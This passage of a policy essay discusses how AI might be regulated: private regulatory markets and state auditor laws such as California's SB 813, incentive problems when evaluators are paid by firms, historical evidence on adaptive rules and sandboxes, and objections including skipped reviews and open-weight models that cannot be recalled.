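Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of dangerous errors, and license private regulators to make sure companies achieved them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let unsafe products through. A private regulator could rewrite its tests within weeks of a new capability appearing, whereas a government agency might need a year.

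American states have begun to adopt a looser version, in which companies choose whether to take part. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for the idea, announced in April that Virginia had ordered a study of it, and later welcomed a bill that Connecticut's legislators had passed. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems against state law. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

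Evaluators may go easy on the companies that pay them. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were paid by boat owners, and many of their inspections were worthless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of a 2025 draft bill, shows how a law could have made these incentives worse. The draft would have made certified AI products immune from some injury claims, and its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Companies would then have had a strong reason to seek the most lenient evaluator, and victims would have borne the losses from the companies' mistakes.

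Boiler insurers were also private, but they lost money when a boiler they had passed exploded. Legislators could copy that incentive by making evaluators pay part of the damages when a product they approved causes harm. They could also have public testers re-examine a random sample of approved models. This re-testing needs the expert staff that governments already struggle to hire, so private evaluators can add to public capacity but can't replace it.

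### How adaptive rules have worked in practice

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for American programmes that had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and had gathered new evidence to do so. Of the 32 reported initiatives it considered, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that officials had kept any of them. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything new. The highway safety agency had published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff could not recall using them to change a rule.

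The Environmental Protection Agency's air pollution programme was the best of the five. In 1977 Congress told the agency to review its standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued, but it still revised many standards, loosening some and tightening others. Congress also paid for extra research on airborne particles before the reviews. Regulators first targeted visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles to disease. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounted for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation.

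All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, but another agency certifies aircraft. The board had made more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them. Utah's separation is weaker, because the office that audits the pilot projects also helps decide when they advance, and one of its official aims is to foster innovation.

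The closest precedent for the acne pilot is in medicine. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing", in which regulators approve a drug earlier for a limited group, watch those patients closely and then revise the licence. Traditional monitoring after approval was much weaker because, as McCray and colleagues point out, a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, question their own choice of treatment and take the time to file a report.

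The evidence on sandboxes is thinner. Cornelli and colleagues, in a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar firms outside it. That suggests sandboxes help start-ups, but it doesn't show that they protect customers or lead to better rules. Governments have also been slow to set them up. The EU told member states to have AI sandboxes running by August 2026, then postponed the deadline to August 2027. In the United States, Utah's sandbox agreements can last three years at most, whereas a bill Senator Cruz introduced in 2025 would allow federal waivers of up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

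### Objections

Broad duties give agencies and courts power that legislators might otherwise keep. Dickinson and Frazier welcome giving this power to courts, because judges can apply a legal standard such as "reasonable care" to new facts one case at a time. But companies may wait years to learn what such a standard requires, as they have with copyright. One remedy is to pair the duty with an optional technical standard, as the EU does, but the technical standard has to be ready in time.

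Frequent change is also expensive. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather have a poor rule than a changing one, and officials told them that their budgets didn't allow for re-examining old rules. Firms can plan more easily if changes come on known dates with a fixed notice period. Small companies will still find it harder to keep up than large ones, so frequent revision makes most sense where mistakes are serious and knowledge is growing quickly.

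The most serious objection to adaptive rules is that reviews have so often been skipped. Under an ordinary review clause, the old rule then stays in force, and people who want a change may have to sue. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless it is renewed, so opponents of a good safety law in a divided Congress would only have to block its renewal. In Utah, physicians keep approving every prescription until the company produces enough evidence, which gives the company a strong reason to produce it. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will write many adaptive statutes, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

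A design like Utah's also works only if officials can tighten the rule again. The state can halt prescribing by Nolla's software within a day, but no regulator can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. For those models, developers would have to produce the evidence before release.
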